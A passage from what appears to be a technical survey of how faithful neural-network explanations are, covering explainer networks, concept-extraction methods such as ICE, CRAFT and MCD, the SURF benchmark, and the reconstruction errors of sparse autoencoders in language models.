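Four more comparisons used networks that each recognised a single kind of animal. In all eleven comparisons, training on reconstruction raised the error rate, by between 0.14 and 8.71 percentage points. Training on classification gave a lower error rate than training on reconstruction in ten of the eleven, and a lower error rate than the original network in seven.

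It is a bad sign if an explainer classifies images more accurately than the network it explains. If the network's error rate is 6.12% and the explainer's is 5.22%, their answers must differ on at least 0.9% of the images. Zhang and colleagues did not count the classification-trained versions as explanations, because those versions had learned from the classification loss and not from the network.

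### Turning activations back into images

Schneider and Vlachos's method, ClaDec, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a decoder to turn a layer's activation back into the input image. Details may be missing from the rebuilt image because the classifier discarded them or because the decoder blurred them. To separate these causes, they also train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder learns to preserve the image instead of classifying it. They attribute a missing detail to the classifier only if the reference autoencoder's reconstruction keeps it.

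On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, neither decoder recovered the detailed texture of handbags, so its absence from ClaDec's output was not evidence about the classifier. The reference decoder recovered the handbags' grey tones but ClaDec did not, which suggests that the classifier does not rely on them.

In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) also trained new classifiers on the rebuilt images. On CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, they decoded the second-to-last layer of a ResNet. ClaDec's images had a higher reconstruction loss than the reference's (0.057 compared with 0.002), but a new classifier was more accurate on them (60.2% compared with 53.2%). The ResNet's layer had kept less of the image but more of the information used to classify it. When they decoded the last layer,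 accuracy was lower on ClaDec's images (38.9%) than on the reference's (50.8%).

An extension adds a classification loss, computed by running the original classifier on the rebuilt image $\hat X$ and comparing its answer with the correct label $Y$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(C(\hat X),Y\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. For a VGG network on Fashion-MNIST, the results were:

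| Weight $\alpha$ | Reconstruction loss of the images | Accuracy of a new classifier trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came with an 11% rise in reconstruction loss. Removing the reconstruction term multiplied that loss by 38 and produced images that people could not recognise. As $\alpha$ rose, the handles of different handbags became more alike.

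Schneider and Vlachos interpret the images at high $\alpha$ as more faithful to the classifier, but this is doubtful because the added loss uses the correct labels. If the classifier misclassifies a bag as a shirt, the loss rewards the decoder for producing an image that the classifier classifies as a bag, which hides the mistake the explanation should reveal.

### Combining the objectives

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) point out in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* that an explainer trained only to match a network's output could present the output itself as the explanation, which would be perfectly faithful but useless. Their explanation network compresses a layer's activation into a few features, whose weighted sum has to reproduce the original network's score for a class. To keep the explainer from simply copying that score, they add a penalty on overlapping features and a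 term for reconstructing the activation.

Much of an activation may be irrelevant to the class, so the reconstruction term allows the explainer to reconstruct only part of it. The term averages $\log(1+qQ_k)$ over the entries, where $Q_k$ is the average squared error on entry $k$ and $q$ is a constant. The logarithm grows slowly for large errors, so the explainer can leave large errors on some entries and reconstruct others well. Qi and colleagues call this a sparse reconstruction autoencoder. It is sparse in that it reconstructs only some entries, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder uses only a few features at a time.

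Researchers built a five-feature explainer for each of 200 bird species, using a layer of 4,096 numbers, and compared three training objectives. The network's scores usually range from 0 to 50. On test images, the average error in the score was 0.13 with training on the output alone, 0.17 with the combined objective, and 4.00 with reconstruction alone. When the approximate score replaced the real one, the predicted species stayed the same in 100% of cases with training on the output alone, 99.99% with the combined objective, and 69% with reconstruction alone.

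The combined objective produced more distinct features with little increase in output loss. Its features scored 0.66 on a measure of overlap where 0 means none, compared with 0.98 for the output-only features. But each test set held about 2,000 pictures of other species and at most ten of the species being explained, so the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence about how the network identifies that species.

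Qi and colleagues also asked 30 people to sort photographs of four similar gulls. The sorting matched the network's predictions 72% of the time with heatmaps of the features, 62% with a single heatmap and 56% with none. The method worked much worse on earlier layers, where the average error in the score ranged from 3.95 to 10.88.

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2021) combines similar objectives in a system called FLINT. FLINT trains a classifier and its explainer together, and also has a version for networks that are already trained. The explainer reads some of the classifier's hidden layers, computes 24 to 36 features called attributes, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them. The training objective has terms for matching the classifier's output, for rebuilding the input image from the attributes, and for using few attributes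 per image but many across the dataset. The last requirement is partly meant to keep the attributes from copying the class scores in a different order.

| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Explainer's accuracy | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
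| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

On QuickDraw, the explainer and the classifier differ in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but they disagree on 9.2% of the sketches. Their agreement is therefore 90.8%, compared with 71% under the baseline that Stanton and colleagues described for two classifiers this accurate.

### When the explainer solves the task itself

An explainer with enough capacity can learn to classify the input itself and then produce an explanation that only encodes its answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this with L2X, a method that jointly trains a selector network, which picks the important parts of an input, and a predictor network, which classifies the input from those parts alone. On handwritten digits, the predictor was still right 96% of the time when the selector could pick only one pixel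 per image.

One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the class in its choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned to decode that choice. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective itself can favour this encoding. If the objective penalises each extra feature, the input fully determines the class, and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution selects at most one feature.

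A selector trained with the same kind of objective can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's death. The selector can pick the appropriate image and omit troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin level from which image was picked.

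Training on the network's outputs instead of the correct labels removes the reward for correcting the network, but a selector could encode those outputs just as easily. Jethani and colleagues guard against this with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on random selections in which each feature has an even chance of being included. The choice of features then carries no information about the class, so the evaluator cannot learn a code. It scores a selection by how well the selected values themselves predict the answer. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector against this kind of predictor from the start.

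EVAL-X works on selections of input features, so explainers that compute new features need other checks. One check is to measure how often the explainer agrees with the network on inputs that the network misclassifies. An explainer that has learned the task independently tends to give the correct answer on these inputs instead of the network's. A simple final step, like the weighted sums in FLINT and in Qi and colleagues' method, makes it easier to follow how the features produce the answer, but the layers that compute the features can still do the classification themselves.

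Another check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. Schneider and Vlachos did this with a classifier that had random weights and 10% accuracy. A new classifier trained on images decoded from it still reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 89.5% when the original classifier was fully trained. Most of that accuracy came from information about the image that survives even random layers, so it is weak evidence of what the trained classifier had learned.

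Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because FLINT's classifier and explainer differ in their final layers. They suggest that anyone who needs that guarantee could discard the classifier's final layers and let the explainer make the decisions. In their tests, this would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on QuickDraw and 3.7 on Fashion-MNIST. The weighted sum of attributes would then be the model's final step, but the attributes would still come from the hidden layers of an ordinary network.

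## Concept explanations of image classifiers

Concept methods also describe a layer's activation in simpler terms, using properties that a person can see in a picture, such as stripes, wheels or grass. Unsupervised methods find these concepts without labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes these methods in two steps. The first extracts concepts from the activations of many images, which amounts to learning a dictionary of directions. The second estimates how much each concept matters to the network's output. The user sees a few example images for each concept and its importance.

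### Finding the concepts

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three sizes, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records the network's activation for it. It then groups segments with similar activations using k-means clustering, discards segments far from the centre of their group, and treats each remaining group as a concept.

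ACE loses information at nearly every stage. Enlarging the segments hides their original size, and discarding outliers removes features that are rare in the class. The groups also don't record how far each segment is from the group's centre. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) that this makes it difficult to turn an ACE explanation back into a prediction, and therefore to measure how much information was lost.

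Their own method, ICE, splits the activation $h$ at each position in the image into a sum:

$$h=\sum_k s_k\,p_k+r$$

The vectors $p_k$ are the concept directions for a class, and $s_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ at that position. The remainder $r$ is what the concepts don't capture. ICE uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which makes the remainders as small as it can while keeping the directions and amounts non-negative, so concepts can only add to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts, preserved the network's predictions slightly better, but people found the NMF concepts easier to interpret.

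CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of images that the network assigned to a class. It averages each crop's activation over all positions, which discards information about where things were in the crop. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factors their activations at an earlier layer to split the concept into narrower ones. When people were asked whether a crop fitted better with the narrower concept or the original one, they chose the narrower one about 75% of the time.

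ConceptSHAP instead learns directions that preserve the classification. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) measure how closely the activation at each position aligns with each direction, then set weak alignments to zero and rescale the rest, both of which discard information. A small network rebuilds the activations from these numbers, and the original network's remaining layers classify them. Training raises the probability of the correct label, so it can reward concepts that correct the network's mistakes.

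*FACE* (2025) approximates a network's activations with NMF and adds a penalty for KL divergence between the network's predictions on the original and rebuilt activations. It reports more faithful explanations than existing methods on three image datasets.

### Importances and example images

ACE ranks concepts by their TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which the class score would rise if the activation moved slightly in the concept's direction. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the rise, so a concept that slightly raises the class score for every image can outrank one that raises it a lot for most images.

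ICE usually works just before the network's final step, which averages the activation over positions and computes each class score with a linear formula. If $w$ is the weight vector for a class, $b$ is a constant and bars denote averages over positions, the score is

$$b+\sum_k \bar s_k\,(p_k\cdot w)+\bar r\cdot w$$

ICE shows the user every term in the sum except the last, which comes from the remainder. Kůr and colleagues prove that contributions like these, plus the constant, always add up to the score of the rebuilt activation, which can differ from the network's score. In the toy example, the activation is $(10,1)$ and the score is $2h_2-1$. If the only concept is the first entry, its contribution is 0 and the total is −1, which is the rebuilt activation's score. The network's score is 1, and the missing 2 is in the remainder.

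CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network. It measures a concept's importance by its Sobol index, the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves that concept. The index has no sign, so it does not show whether the concept counts for or against the class.

The example images can lose information too, because the methods usually pick images where a concept is strongest. ICE highlights only regions where the concept's value is above half of its range. Users therefore see little of the weak and moderate cases, which also contribute to scores.

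Still, the images can reveal something useful about a network. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for recognising basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

### Dropping or keeping the remainder

One way to make an ICE explanation exact is to classify images with the approximation itself in place of the network's final layers, as Zhang, Madumal and colleagues suggest. With 30 or more concepts, this lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%. However, they considered only the top five classes as candidates, which is easier than choosing among all 1,000.

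MCD keeps the remainder in the explanation. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, allow a concept to be a subspace with many dimensions instead of a single direction. They cluster the activations into subspaces and then add one more, the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts. Every activation is then exactly a sum of one part per concept and a part in the complement, $h=\sum_l h^l+h^\perp$. After averaging over positions, each class score is exactly

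$$b+\sum_l h^l\cdot w+h^\perp\cdot w$$

This holds for any choice of subspaces, even random ones, because the complement contains whatever they leave out. In the toy example, the first entry contributes 0, the complement contributes 2 and the constant is −1. These add up to the correct score of 1, so the explanation is lossless even though its only named concept contributes nothing to the score.

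Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the class's weight vector lies within the named concepts. If $w^\perp$ is the part of $w$ in the complement, the completeness score is

$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

For the toy example, $\eta$ is zero. In their main tests, they added concepts until $\eta$ reached 0.5, which can leave up to half of the squared length of the weights unexplained. This took an average of 4.8 subspaces with about 44 dimensions each, compared with 147 single directions from PCA. For a picture of a police van, the concepts seemed to correspond to features such as livery, blue lights and tyres. The complement mostly covered the background and lowered the score.

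The completeness score depends on how the network was trained. Five concepts for station wagons reached 0.89 on one ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on another trained with a newer procedure. The score also does not account for the activations, so a complement with a small share of the weights can still contribute a lot to an image where its activation is large.

### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh and colleagues define completeness differently, as the share of the network's accuracy that the concepts can recover. If $A_c$ is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts, $A_f$ the network's accuracy and $A_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

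$$\frac{A_c-A_r}{A_f-A_r}$$

The completeness score applies to a set of concepts, because a concept may be useless without the others. Suppose a network classifies images by whether the number of concepts present is odd, and each concept is present half the time. All the concepts together give a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one reduces it to 0. ConceptSHAP divides the total among the concepts using Shapley values, so here each would get an equal share. TCAV might miss these concepts altogether, because it assumes that a concept pushes the output in a consistent direction.

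This completeness score compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the network's answers. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so this score means that predictions from the concepts were about 89% accurate. But two classifiers with these accuracies could disagree on as many as 21% of reviews if they made mistakes on different reviews.

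Kůr and colleagues asked how well any function of the concepts could recover the network's outputs. They tested five ways of extracting 5 to 50 concepts from a ResNet-50, and trained new final steps to predict the network's scores from the concepts. The new steps reduced the error by at most about 9%, which suggests that most of the error came from information missing from the concepts, although a better final step might exist.

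### Deletion tests

Many researchers test faithfulness by removing concepts in order of importance and measuring how much the network's accuracy falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the explanation found what the network relies on. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the top five ACE concepts caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

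Kumar and Ahuja argue that these tests are unreliable, partly because it is unclear how to delete a concept. ACE's test paints over the relevant pixels in grey, MCD's fills them in from their surroundings, and CRAFT's sets the concept's amount to zero. None of these methods is guaranteed to remove one concept completely without changing the others.

Deletion can also produce images or activations unlike any the network normally processes. The network may misclassify a police van with grey patches because of the patches rather than the missing concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features.

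An uninformative explanation can also easily produce a steep fall. Vielhaben and colleagues note that a single concept covering the whole object would produce the steepest possible fall but tell the user little about how the network recognises the object.

### Testing the explanation a user sees

Other tests compare outputs directly. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues rebuild the activation from ICE's concepts, pass it through the original final layer, and compare the true class's score or the top class with the original network's. Yeh and colleagues do something similar with their small trained network. Kumar and Ahuja object that both procedures ignore the importances shown to the user, so an explanation with completely wrong importances could get a perfect score. Both procedures also measure error only on the predicted or correct class, and require a calculation a reader could not easily follow.

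Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), uses only the concept amounts and their stated importances. For class $j$, the surrogate's score is

$$\hat y_j=b_j+\sum_k \alpha_{jk}\,c_{jk}$$

where $c_{jk}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{jk}$ is its importance. The network's final layer already has this form, with one concept per class. The direction of the class's weight vector is the concept, and the vector's length is the importance.

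SURF measures the average absolute error in the scores of all classes, and also the error in the probabilities. With $p_{ij}$ for the network's probability of class $j$ on image $i$, $q_{ij}$ for the surrogate's and $n$ for the number of images, the probability error is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j\lvert p_{ij}-q_{ij}\rvert$$

Kumar and Ahuja use both the probability error and the score error because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to interpret, but it depends mostly on the top classes. The score error counts every class equally but has no fixed scale.

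The test of random importances described earlier was part of a larger check that compared SURF with the two older measures on a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101. The check started with the perfect explanation, then randomised the importances, and finally randomised the directions as well. A good measure should give a larger error at each step. The table gives top-class agreement followed by probability error.

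| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE's | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure rated the completely random explanation best, and ICE's measure could not detect random importances. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, although its probability error was nearly the same for the half-random and fully random ones. Its score error separated them more clearly, at 2.70 and 3.17 respectively.

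### How faithful the explanations are

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The methods included CDISCO, which finds directions by another matrix factorisation, and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that finds concepts in image segments. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned 505 directions shared by all classes, or five per class on average, and used five at a time.

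| Method | Top-class agreement | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |

ICE nearly always chose the same class as the network, but its probabilities were far off. An error of 0.63 could mean, for example, that the network gave a class 95% and the surrogate gave it 32%. ConceptSHAP and CRAFT had almost the same probability error as the fully random explanation, and CDISCO's was higher.

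The SAE again had the lowest errors on two other object classifiers, but on one of them MCD matched the top class more often (89% compared with 72%). On a network that identifies attributes of faces, MCD matched 97% of the network's answers and the SAE matched 82%. On a network that estimates people's ages, the SAE's estimates differed from the network's by 3.7 years on average.

One reason Kumar and Ahuja give for the large errors is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. For example, the surrogate must use concepts found in pictures of aeroplanes to compute the aeroplane score even for a picture of a chair, which those concepts may fit badly. The SAE avoids this problem because it finds its concepts in images of all the classes.

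The other reason is that most of the methods don't require their concepts to account for the full class scores. ICE and MCD account for the full scores only if their remainders are included, and users can't interpret those remainders. Kumar and Ahuja therefore set MCD's remainder to zero in the benchmark.

Adding concepts did not reliably improve the explanations. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues had found that ICE became more faithful with more concepts, but they tested only the correct class's score or the top five classes. Extra concepts may describe a class's own images better without improving that class's scores on other images.

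The benchmark is a demanding test for methods designed to explain one class at a time. It may also be unfair to CRAFT, whose importances are shares of variation, not weights for calculating a score. But if readers can't use the importances to calculate a score, they have no obvious way to get from the explanation to the prediction. The comparison also favours MCD, because each of its five concepts can contain dozens of numbers.

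SURF compares outputs and applies only to a network's final layer, where the remaining calculation is linear. It therefore does not test whether the earlier layers detect a "wheel" concept from the wheels in an image.

SURF does not measure interpretability either, and an explanation that scores badly on it may still help people. Fel, Picard and colleagues asked people to predict the answers of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Those who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had seen none. On a harder task, distinguishing two species of fox, the explanations seemed to make people's predictions worse, with 52% correct compared with 60% without them.

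## Sparse autoencoders in language models

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) did well in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark partly because it used one dictionary for all classes. A shared dictionary matters even more in a language model, because ordinary text is not sorted into classes. SAEs are now a standard way to look for concepts in a language model's activations, and researchers have studied their errors closely.

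### Superposition

A language model's activation for one token is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, one for each unit. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that individual units tend to encode many concepts at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it gives each concept a direction, and the directions overlap.

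Overlapping directions work only if few concepts occur together. For example, suppose a two-number activation represents three concepts, whose directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its real strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is zero.

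In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found through mathematical analysis that standard SAEs generally shrink or lose the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $h$ with $d$ entries, the encoder computes $m$ numbers called latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder adds up dictionary directions in those amounts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

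$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these amounts to zero. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make $\hat h$ close to $h$.

In the older design, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the training loss is $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k|z_k|$. The penalty makes the description sparse but also distorts it. If an activation is $a$ times a single direction of length 1, the SAE minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$. The best $z$ is $a-\lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the amount by $\lambda/2$, and it sets amounts smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

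Gao and colleagues avoid this bias with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity in advance, and the training loss is only the squared error. Another rule, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Large SAEs tend to contain many "dead" latents that never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the team's tests. With countermeasures, only 7% died in the largest SAE.

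To find out what a latent means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, and often ask another language model to describe what those texts have in common. Peng and colleagues give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples. These labels describe the latents but not the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Calling that part $r$, the activation is

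$$h=\hat h+r$$

This is true by definition, even for an untrained SAE, because $r$ is whatever is left over. Keeping $r$ makes the description lossless, as MCD's complement does, but $r$ has no labels.

Keeping the reconstruction error $r$ is still useful in experiments. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain that a researcher who changes the latents from $z$ to $z'$ and passes on the new reconstruction also deletes $r$, which mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the deletion. Passing on $h+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$ instead keeps $r$ and changes only the chosen latents. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, include $r$ as "error nodes" for a similar reason.

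### Measuring the splice cost

Researchers measure the effect of splicing an SAE into a language model by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, running the later layers, and recording the rise in cross-entropy. They usually report the rise in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than before, as a geometric average over tokens.

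Many papers report "loss recovered" instead, which compares the SAE with a deliberately damaged model:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{damaged}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{damaged}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the damage used as the baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 nats and rises to 2.7 with the SAE. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12.5, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. If a milder form of damage raises it only to 4.5, the same SAE recovers 90%.

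Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% by the first method. But GPT-4 with this SAE inserted had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This comparison can also mislead, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. Still, it shows how little we can learn from the 98.2% figure alone. Researchers continue to use zeroed activations as the baseline, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

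Delisle and Tan report how much the predictions of nine language models worsen when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at a middle layer of each model. The table also gives the share of the activation variance along the single strongest direction, and how much of the remaining variance the SAE left unexplained. In the "bypass" version, the SAE does not have to reconstruct the strongest direction.

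| Model | Variance in strongest direction | Other variance unexplained | Splice cost (nats) | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
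| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Pythia-70M has the smallest unexplained share outside the strongest direction but the second-highest splice cost, so reconstruction loss is a poor guide to output loss when comparing models. The splice costs could probably be lower, because the dictionaries had only four times as many latents as the activation has entries, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only 5 million tokens from Wikipedia. The splice costs also come from a single training run per model.

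### Bypassing the strongest direction

The strongest direction comes from "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation, mostly at a few tokens. These values depend little on the text, but the model needs them because they cause other tokens to attend to the tokens where they occur.

An SAE can reconstruct this direction exactly with one latent that points along it, or with several that point only partly along it. For example, suppose the activation is $(80,0)$, where the first entry is the component along the strongest direction. The directions $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.8,-0.6)$, each scaled by 50, give $(40,30)+(40,-30)=(80,0)$, because the second entries cancel. TopK does not penalize the solution with more latents as long as it fits within the limit of 64.

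Different training runs therefore find different combinations. Deleting one latent from a combination also does a lot of damage, because it breaks the cancellation. In the example, it leaves $(40,30)$, where the second entry should be zero. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by deleting only the part of a latent's contribution outside the strongest direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from deleting the whole contribution.

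As a result, a ranking of latents by importance can mostly reflect chance differences between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run. Adding a penalty on the size of the amounts raised the share of matched latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. The penalty favours a single well-aligned latent, which in the example needs a total amount of 80 instead of 100.

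These combinations also use up the limited number of latents the SAE can activate on each token. In Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents on tokens with massive activations were at least partly aligned with the strongest direction, which left almost none to represent the content. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 were partly aligned with it, compared with about 3 in GPT-2.

The bypass removes the strongest direction from each activation, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the removed part back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, it lowered the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction from 33.0% to 21.8%, and reduced the performance loss from splicing in the reconstruction by 44%. About two-thirds of the reconstruction improvement came from the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations. Elsewhere, the bypass reduced the performance loss by 0.6% to 10.6%.

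Part of the bypassed reconstruction is a copy of the original activation, so some improvement might come just from having one more number. Delisle and Tan checked this by allowing only 63 latents plus the copied number. In Qwen, this kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction.

### What the error contains

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-4. In the form that Zaher and colleagues use, the unexplained fraction of the variance is

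$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k)$$

where $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but $B(k)$ does not. With Gao and colleagues' constants, $B(k)$ is about $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$. For 32 active latents, the formula gives an unexplained fraction of about 42% with 131,000 latents in the dictionary, 30% with 16 million, and 20% with infinitely many.

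The 20% is an extrapolation from a single layer. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor only slightly, to about 18% with 128, and makes the description harder to read. It can also make the description less accurate. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50.

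Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come from noise or other structure that has no sparse description. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear formulas to predict the error vector $r$ from $h$, using 150,000 activations and publicly released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On another 97,000 activations, the formulas accounted for about half of the variation in $r$, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The squared length of $r$ was easier to predict. The paper's headline figure is over 90% of the variation, and most SAEs fell between 70% and 95%.

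An error is easy to predict if the SAE always misses the same directions. For example, if an SAE dropped the second entry of every two-entry activation, the error would be $(0,h_2)$, which is a linear function of the activation. But predicting the error this way does not explain it, because the formula takes the full activation as input and its output has no labels.

Engels and colleagues divide the unexplained variance into three parts:

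- Absent features are ones that the dictionary is too small to include. This part shrinks as the dictionary grows.
- Linear error is also predictable from the activation, but it seems to remain however large the dictionary is.
- Nonlinear error is what remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction.

At the middle layers studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. At other layers it fell slightly. For one SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the predictable error (absent features plus linear error) and the nonlinear error were about equal. The split between absent features and linear error is less certain, because it depends on extending the observed trends to dictionaries that nobody has trained.

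Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself creates much of the nonlinear error, for instance by activating latents in slightly wrong amounts. They trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on predictable error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. This fits the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small. Computing the activations with a slower, more careful method reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so inaccurate activations from the encoder cannot be the main cause of the nonlinear error.

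Both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Massive activations are unlikely to explain these results. In the same two families of released SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction was only about 2% to 5% higher outside the strongest direction than overall.

### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Gurnee found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAE errors were in especially damaging directions.

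But a completely random direction is a weak baseline, because most such directions hardly resemble the differences between real activations, and the later layers may be insensitive to them. Other researchers therefore tried moving each activation towards another real one. Lee (2024) points out that this baseline is also flawed, because it subtracts part of the original activation and so removes information as well as adding an error.

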